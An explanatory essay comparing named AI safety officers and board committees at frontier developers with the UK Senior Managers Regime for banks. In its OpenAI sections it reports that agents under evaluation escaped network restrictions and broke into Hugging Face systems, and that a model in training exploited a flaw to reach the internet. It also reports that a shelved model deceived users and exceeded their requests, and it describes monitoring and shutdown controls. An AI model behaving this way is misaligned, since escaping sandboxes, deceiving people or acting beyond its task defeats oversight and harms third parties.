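# Safety Officers Named by AI Developers and Senior Managers Approved by Regulators

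## What it means to make one person answerable

Individual accountability means making a named person answer for how a company handles a risk, in addition to whatever the company itself owes. Some companies that build advanced AI models do this voluntarily, by naming a staff member as responsible for safety or by assigning safety to a board committee. Banks and most other financial firms in the United Kingdom are legally subject to the Senior Managers Regime, under which a regulator must approve a person before they take a top job. If the firm later breaks the rules in that person's area, the regulator can fine them or ban them from the industry for doing too little to prevent it. Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness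 of banks and insurers.

### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's heavier duties apply only to these large companies.

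A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. California's threshold for severe harm is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The company first describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company then tests its models for those abilities. If a model has them, the company adds protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Finally, somebody has to decide whether the protections are good enough for release.

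Developers wrote the early frameworks voluntarily, as the California Legislature acknowledged in its findings. It also found that some developers reported too little, so it required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest, but the list does not include appointing a responsible person.

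An earlier text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which the National Law Review summarised, would have made developers "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the wording on internal governance practices now matches California's, and the listed requirements no longer include designating personnel.

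A developer that names a safety officer therefore does so by choice. Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in September 2023, two years before California's law, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. The commitment was in the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The current version keeps the post and describes the RSO as a "designated member of staff" who puts the policy into practice.

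A company can redefine a role it created voluntarily. GovAI notes that in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since a rewrite in February 2026, it has committed to delay only in particular situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer who stops alone may let the least careful ones set the pace. That may be right, but the document that defines the officer's job changed substantially without any public authority having to agree. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the company's board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body separate from management.

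### Responsible, accountable, liable

People use these three words as if they meant the same thing, and a great deal of confusion about safety officers comes from that.

Suppose a bank lets an AI model decide who gets a personal loan, and the model begins to approve people who cannot repay. An analyst whose job is to check a sample of the model's decisions every month is *responsible* for that check. The head of retail lending never looks at the sample, but he is *accountable* because he must explain the bad loans to the board and the regulator, including what he knew, what he asked for and why he left the model running. If the regulator can fine him personally or bar him from the industry for doing too little, he is also *liable*.

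An analyst can do a task for years without anyone asking her to justify it. A chief executive who appears before a parliamentary committee has to explain himself, but he may do it badly and suffer nothing worse than embarrassment. So when a company announces that it has put someone "in charge of safety", it establishes only who is responsible for the work, not whether that person must explain their decisions or can be penalised for them.

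The loan example is close to current British practice. Noon (2026), in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, recounts that the FCA and the PRA once consulted on whether AI needed its own named responsibility under the Senior Managers Regime. The feedback was against it, and the regulators instead confirmed that the manager who already answers for a business area also answers for the AI that people use inside it. In the retail lending example given by Noon, an emeritus professor who advises company boards, the manager must be able to show reasonable steps to oversee the system, and can otherwise face a personal investigation and sanction. The regime covers financial firms, so a developer that trains a model and sells it to the bank has no manager in the same position.

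Writers on the subject use "answerability" differently. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, use it for the duty to explain, and keep "accountability" for an explanation that can lead to a consequence, such as a correction, a change in the institution or a sanction. They would say that the chief executive in front of the committee is answerable but not accountable. The choice of labels matters less than the substance, and they argue that if the record of a decision can change nothing, the name on it "is decoration". Separate words for explaining and for being open to punishment make it easier to see which of them an arrangement provides.

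Three Swedish researchers and a public health professor in London propose giving a named individual defined authority on every consequential decision. They argue that someone can ask an individual afterwards to explain a decision, while responsibility spread across a committee tends to disappear. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 illustrates the concern. Agents under evaluation got round network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Somebody was presumably responsible for watching that traffic, but California's law does not fix in advance which executive has to explain the two months in between.

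One objection is that people who fear punishment for bad outcomes will avoid hard decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging a decision by what the person knew at the time, and by whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. A reasonable decision that turned out badly would then be defensible. The UK test of "reasonable steps" is similar. Whether it works that way in practice is an empirical question, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that none of the theories they draw on establishes that their measures would succeed.

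### Where the Senior Managers Regime came from

Britain created its current regime after an older one, which also relied on named and approved people, had failed. Before 2016, individuals in certain roles at financial firms needed the regulator's approval under the Approved Persons Regime, which was in force when the banks failed in 2008. Taxpayers had to rescue several of them, with a cash outlay that peaked at £133 billion, or more than £2,000 for every person in the country. In 2012 a scandal broke over Libor, a benchmark interest rate that traders at several banks had manipulated, and Parliament set up a commission of ten members from both Houses, including a former Chancellor of the Exchequer and the Archbishop of Canterbury.

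The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the approval system had created a "largely illusory impression of regulatory control over individuals". Regulators had rarely taken enforcement action against approved people at senior level, despite several bank failures. The Commission traced this to how banks divided up work. No one had assigned meaningful responsibilities to particular people, so after a collapse senior bankers could claim ignorance or point to a collective decision, and regulators could rarely hold any one of them responsible. The system also had gaps in coverage that left many of those involved in the Libor scandal beyond the regulator's reach. In its response that October, the FCA (2013) restated the central findings, including that in many cases there was no realistic prospect of action against senior individuals.

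Lord Turnbull, who had sat on the Commission, was blunter when the Lords debated its work in December 2013 (Hansard 2013, *Banking*). He said the old system had only controlled entry into senior posts and had not always managed even that, citing the Reverend Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister who had chaired the Co-operative Bank. This matters for any proposal to have regulators approve AI safety officers, because Britain already had regulatory approval for senior bankers in 2008.

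The Commission's diagnosis was the judgement of politicians and an archbishop who took a great deal of testimony at a time of public anger. There is solid evidence that regulators seldom punished senior bankers, but the claim that bankers took bad risks because they expected no punishment is a plausible inference. The Commission also blamed regulators, credit rating agencies, auditors and governments.

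The Commission proposed a "Senior Persons Regime", in which each key responsibility in a bank would belong to one senior person, even if that person delegated the work or a committee took the decision. A licensing system would cover more junior staff who could do serious harm, and a single set of conduct rules would bind both groups. The Commission also wanted a criminal offence of reckless misconduct and a reversal of the burden of proof. Once a regulator had successfully acted against a bank, the responsible senior people would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps. Parliament later dropped the reversal.

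The government responded quickly, announcing in October 2013 that it would amend a banking bill then before Parliament to carry out a number of the recommendations. Adam Samuel, who reviewed the episode for a compliance journal (Samuel, in *Full of sound and fury*), was not convinced that the will to reform matched the words. The bill became law that December, but the new regime did not start for banks until 7 March 2016, according to the law firm Doyle Clayton in *Extension of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2019). Insurers followed in December 2018 (FCA, 2019). The Treasury minister John Glen (2019), in *Senior Managers and Certification Scheme*, confirmed to Parliament that firms regulated only by the FCA would join on 9 December 2019. That last step brought in by far the most firms, about 47,000 according to Di Lorenzo (2019) in *FCA to extend Senior Managers and Certification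 Regime to solo-regulated firms*. Some of them had until the end of March 2021 to meet the final requirements.

It took almost three years from the Commission's report for the regime to begin, and six and a half for it to reach most of the industry. Anthropic published five versions of its RSP between February and July 2026. Unlike a statute, a company policy can change quickly enough to keep up with the technology, but this also means outsiders can rely on it much less.

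The regime in its present form has a handful of parts:

- Certain top roles, called senior management functions, are open only to people whom the FCA or the PRA has approved.
- A candidate must be "fit and proper", which is a test of honesty, competence and financial soundness.
- Each approved senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a document that the firm files with the regulator.
- Under the duty of responsibility, a regulator can act against a senior manager for a breach in their area if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.
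- Below the senior managers, the Certification Regime makes the firm itself check staff whose jobs allow them to do significant harm.
- Conduct Rules set basic standards of behaviour for most people who work in the firm.

The regulators enforce all this with fines, restrictions and bans.

### Six questions for both systems

A designated officer at an AI developer and an approved senior manager at a bank may do fairly similar daily work. They differ in the arrangements around them, which can be compared by asking six questions.

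1. Who names the person? A developer chooses its own officer. So, in fact, does a bank: the regulator decides on a candidate whom the bank has put forward.
2. What do the parties write down about the job, and does anyone outside the company hold a copy? The old British system failed largely on this point.
3. Who vets the person, and for what? An employer may care most about talent and loyalty. A regulator has reason to ask about honesty, and about whether the candidate has the standing to overrule a colleague.
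4. What standard must the person meet? It might be a policy that the company wrote and can rewrite, or a legal test that applies to every firm in the sector. It might look at outcomes or at the quality of the decision.
5. Who sees the evidence? An explanation that goes only to one's own employer is a weak form of accountability. At most AI laboratories, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, an outsider can at present ask, warn or publish, and cannot stop anything.
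6. What follows a failure? The possibilities run from nothing at all, through dismissal and loss of pay, to a fine, a ban or (for the worst conduct in banking) a criminal charge. Dismissal is the sanction that every company already has, and its weakness as a safeguard is plain enough: the people who decide on it may be the same people who wanted the risk taken.

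## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The job description of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer fits into one paragraph of the company's policy. In version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic gives the officer six duties and leaves room for others:

1. Propose updates to the policy as the need arises.
2. Approve decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments.
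3. Review major contracts, such as partnerships to deploy a model, for consistency with the policy.
4. Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources.
5. Receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy.
6. Make judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies.

The power to approve decisions matters most from day to day because it lets the officer refuse, while an adviser can only object. By reviewing contracts, the officer also has a say in business deals, where a promise to a large customer could commit the company to releasing a model before testing is finished.

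Interpreting the RSP now matters a great deal. Earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls for each level of AI capability. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, and it now looks for a strong argument that the risk is low. Someone has to judge whether an argument is strong, and outsiders no longer have a checklist to compare that judgement against.

### How a decision moves through the company

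Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out its main judgements about danger. The report covers what the models can do, what protections surround them and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also explain in the report why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

The company's own specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews part of the assessment. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then promptly send their decisions, the report and the internal comments to the Board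 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

The Board and the Trust ordinarily learn of a decision after two people have made it. But they receive the criticism along with the conclusion, which is sensible because a director who sees only a finished report cannot tell what the specialists disagreed about.

The procedure changes if Anthropic relies on what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose much of it. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is a good rule, because a company under commercial pressure will want to justify its decisions by pointing to its competitors. But the policy does not assign anyone to decide whether the argument has played a major role. Presumably the officer decides this, as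 a question of interpretation.

The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. On a natural reading both must approve, which gives the officer a veto over his own boss. The policy does not specify who appoints the officer, who can remove him or on what grounds, so an officer who blocked a release would be relying on his personal standing in the company. Anthropic clearly does not assume that its chief executive can always be trusted, since it recommends that the whole industry adopt controls for the most capable models that would stop even a chief executive from bypassing the rules on internal use.

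If Anthropic releases a model between Risk Reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research. The next Risk Report must also discuss whether decisions to deploy models internally between reports still look reasonable, given anything learned since. This resembles the review a financial regulator might carry out after a failure, except that Anthropic reviews its own decisions.

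### How a complaint moves through the company

An Anthropic engineer who believes her team skipped an evaluation that the policy requires can report it under her own name or anonymously. She can take it to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to someone else, and the alternatives must include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings, and, if she is right, correct the problem in proportion to its seriousness.

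The Board hears about a staff member's complaint in a quarterly update even if the investigators reject it. If they uphold it and it involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the Board promptly and "may" also tell the public. Anthropic promises to protect the staff member from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic (2026) reports that in February it widened the reporting channels and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

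If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a Board member. This only partly solves the problem of an officer investigating himself, because the director need not be independent of management. Both the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, sit on the Board. The RSP has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, even though he and the officer approve Risk Reports together. An engineer who thought they had approved a bad assessment would have no guarantee that her complaint would reach a director who had no part in the approval.

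The policy also sets no penalty for any finding. The company decides what correction is "appropriate and proportional", which could mean retraining a team or dismissing the officer.

### Who has held the post

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, was the first Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. The current policy does not name the RSO or require Anthropic to announce a change. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a November 2026 post in which McCandlish introduced himself as a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. He did not mention the RSO title. That may mean nothing, but a bank could not leave its customers or its regulator unsure who holds a senior management function.

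Both men also share in control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned share sale, describes a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. A company whose first members are the seven co-founders will hold that share, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists Kaplan and McCandlish among them. A co-founder who tells a colleague to stop can expect to be heard, while a hired compliance manager often cannot. But he also has a large stake in the company's success, and a chief science officer who signs off the risks of his own company's research has a conflict of roles that an outside body would want to examine before approving him.

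### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The LTBT, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, is the main check on the officer from outside management. The trustees choose new members themselves, and Anthropic has announced that they chose Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. The RSP gave the Trust fairly little to do until April 2026, when version 3.2 gave it the right to regular briefings and the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its staff on the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those staff may not have a close personal relationship with anyone there.

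These powers are useful to people who are not specialists. A former central banker knows a lot about institutions that fail suddenly but is unlikely to spot a badly designed test for sabotage, and he can now call in someone who would.

The Trust has only a right to be consulted on changes to the policy. Its real leverage is its general authority to elect and remove the majority of Anthropic's directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) doubts how far that authority goes. On his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and it looks to him like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

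### What Anthropic has admitted

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP in October 2024 and published four shortfalls. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced the specified tests of a model's ability to work autonomously without updating the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an update. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they might have understated what it could do. In one area, the tests did not establish the safety margin that the policy required so that Anthropic would detect a dangerous ability well before a model reached it.

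Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is believable for a three-day delay. The missing techniques are more serious because without them an evaluation could underestimate a model and so fail at its purpose, although Anthropic thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely.

Anthropic responded to most of the shortfalls by changing its rules. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, reworded the ambiguous passage on autonomy tests, and replaced the fixed safety margin with a looser requirement. For the missing techniques, it mainly tracked its own performance more closely. Testing every three months was pushing teams to hurry, and nobody could calculate the margin with confidence, so the old rules may well have been bad. But the company found the breaches, judged how serious they were and relaxed the rules without needing any outsider to agree.

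About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it has followed the RSP's main procedures. The reviewer checks whether the right people received the right documents on time, not whether their decisions were sound. The RSP does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result. Up to its entry of 26 May 2026, Anthropic's page of policy updates lists shortfalls from 2024 that the company reported itself, but no findings by an outside reviewer.

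### The threshold for automated research

Some of Anthropic's stricter rules take effect when the company reaches a capability threshold, so it matters a great deal who decides that it has reached one. That decision can be hard. For example, Anthropic considers the threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

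"Dramatically" means double the normal rate. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms each triple, which multiplies effective progress by 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise predict and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up.

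In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold as it then stood, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In July it revised the definition so that the threshold would not count as crossed if the overall rate of progress was steady or falling, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The reasoning is coherent, because the company wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady rate is not one. But the revision took effect on 8 July, and the August Risk Report assessed the company's models as of one week later.

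METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, later read a private version of that report along with other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat reported. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

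Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing that relays press reports, the company's S-1 of 26 October contained no warning about the threshold. In an amended version a week later, Anthropic warned that it might imminently meet the threshold, that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, and that it might rewrite the policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that in a second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not crossed the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

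Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. The RSP requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. A company that has met the threshold on the basis of what it expects, without any single model having crossed it, could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. The RSO decides whether it does, as with other judgement calls about applying the policy.

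### The pledge to pause

The largest change to the officer's position came with version 3.0 in February 2026, which removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic worries about who would set the pace if a careful developer stopped alone, and argues that a developer that fell behind this way could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It concedes that it has not yet faced this situation, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated the plans it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone.

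The remaining pledge depends on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet match them. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

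Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether any of these situations applies. The first looks especially unlikely at present, because clear evidence of a safe lead is hard to get when competitors are so close. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that when Amodei explained a delay in November 2026, he described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart.

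The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3 among the Anthropic actions that made him question what kind of company it was, saying that it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied at length with his own list, which included the company's support for California's SB 53, very strict filtering of biology requests and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices had a substantial cost.

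They are good evidence that Anthropic's present leaders are sincere, but much weaker evidence of what the company would do under heavier pressure or different leaders, which is when a binding commitment is useful. The change also weakens the officer in any argument with the chief executive. Under the old rule, an officer who wanted to stop could point to a promise the company had already made. Now he usually has to persuade people that stopping is wise, at a time when they least want to hear it. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a promise nobody expects to keep gives an officer little help either.

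In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. These events supported Anthropic to some extent, because Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 a month earlier that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and this time it slowed down alone. But the company chose the standard and the length of the delay itself, and it can end the delay on its own.

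California's law does not obviously fill the gap, because Anthropic treats the RSP as voluntary and uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond it. Calvin complains that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, which is one of the things the RSO is supposed to control. Amodei now wants legislation with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and regulators who could block training or release. None of his five principles, as Mathur summarizes them, would make a named executive personally answerable for any of this.

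## Safety committees and responsible executives at other developers

Anthropic's policy puts one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, at the centre of its safety decisions. OpenAI has no such post. Under its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group gives advice, the chief executive decides, and a committee of directors can review his decisions. The framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

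OpenAI's framework covers only very large harms, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. California's legal threshold is far lower, and the company keeps a second document for its legal duties.

### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from across OpenAI. Before a release that might be dangerous, it receives one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards, including how well each one works and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is a little odd for a safety body, since the right recommendation will sometimes be very disruptive.

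The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. He can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Altman could overrule the group if it opposed a release, then appoint different people the following year. Anthropic's officer appears to have a veto, which puts him in a stronger position on paper.

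OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's directors must approve a decision that relies heavily on such an argument, but OpenAI's conditions do not require any director's approval.

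OpenAI's directors are involved through the Safety and Security Committee, which the company formed in May 2024. That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The framework that followed two months later lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, but gives "the Board" the power to reverse decisions.

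The two descriptions may be compatible, because a committee could delay a release while the full board considers reversing the decision to release. Two state attorneys general have since attached conditions to the committee. But the framework does not require the committee to approve a release beforehand, so a release goes ahead unless the directors intervene.

OpenAI has also had a head of preparedness, a title similar to that of Anthropic's officer. The framework's decision rules give that person no role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, only lists the post among several whose holders may propose changes to the text. It is unclear how the job now fits into the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among senior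 staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, and a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI had not previously named the executive who oversees this work.

In its section on responsibility for managing risk, the Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The directors of the Irish company oversee the risks for EU purposes. A regulator can identify which company to sue, but the section doesn't identify an executive who must explain a particular decision.

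### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the most concrete change, a monitoring system that checks every token a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its more capable models.

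The system had not been running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, publicly explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, though the framework did not require him to do so.

Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The September announcement set out stronger safeguards but still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI could fairly argue that it had now specified the safeguards its rule required, but the company had written the rule itself, decided what would satisfy it and concluded that it had complied.

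OpenAI has since added more checks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Staff prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and regularly tests the training environment by having its strongest models try to break out.

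On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training exploited a network configuration flaw and gained limited internet access. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

These measures take money and time and make another escape less likely, but they do much less to establish who is accountable for a decision. In the November post, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every release within its scope, so "may" looks like a weaker commitment. It could also be imprecise wording, since the post covers many decisions during training that the older rules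 did not cover.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports Jain's explanation that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

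Under the framework, the decision was up to Altman or his delegate. Jain explained the decision publicly, but she had the power to make it only if Altman had designated her. OpenAI presented it as the company's decision. It is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, whether Altman needed persuading, or whether the board committee played any part.

The episode is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI can stop a commercially important release, but weak evidence that the directors can, because management may have made the decision without them. Few people will insist on knowing who was responsible when a company has been careful. If OpenAI had released the model and someone had been harmed, everyone involved in the decision would have had a reason to play down their part.

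### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that all five of these companies have published safety policies with capability thresholds. None of the versions they published in 2025 gave one named person the job that Anthropic gives its officer.

Google DeepMind's councils, including an AGI Safety Council, reviewed the company's plans for a model that was approaching a dangerous ability, and general release had to wait until the appropriate body accepted the safety argument. At Meta, "a leadership team" could approve a model, ask for more testing or demand stronger safeguards.

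Microsoft assigned the final decision on a high-risk model by title, to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme or their delegates. This is clearer than assigning it to a council, but because there was more than one officer and they could delegate, there is still some doubt about who decided in a given case.

Amazon sent worrying test results to the senior vice president of the team that had built the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, and senior leaders then decided whether to release the model. The senior vice president has an obvious interest in releasing it. Including the security chief helps, provided that he can prevail over the senior vice president when the model is late.

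xAI came closest to individual responsibility. It intended to designate an owner for each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. But an owner whose job is to reduce one risk does not necessarily decide on a release, and the model might be dangerous for a reason that falls between two owners.

### The White House Accord

Executives from six companies signed a joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

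The one-page document calls for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
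4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator.

The second and fourth layers depend on each other. Executives can ignore an internal team that checks their work if it reports only to them, but the team is harder to silence if it also reports to directors. The committee needs the team because part-time directors cannot find faults in a monitoring system by themselves. Banks have a similar arrangement in which internal auditors report to a board committee.

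OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already looks like the fourth layer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not by itself, because its trustees are not a board committee. A committee of outside directors is less independent in a company where one shareholder can replace the whole board.

The Accord calls for a team, an auditor and a committee but no named executive, so a company could comply fully without making any individual answerable. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the Accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it creates no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might later write into law.

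OpenAI has taken the clearest step that a signatory has tied to the Accord. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work supports its commitments under the Accord. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, while METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

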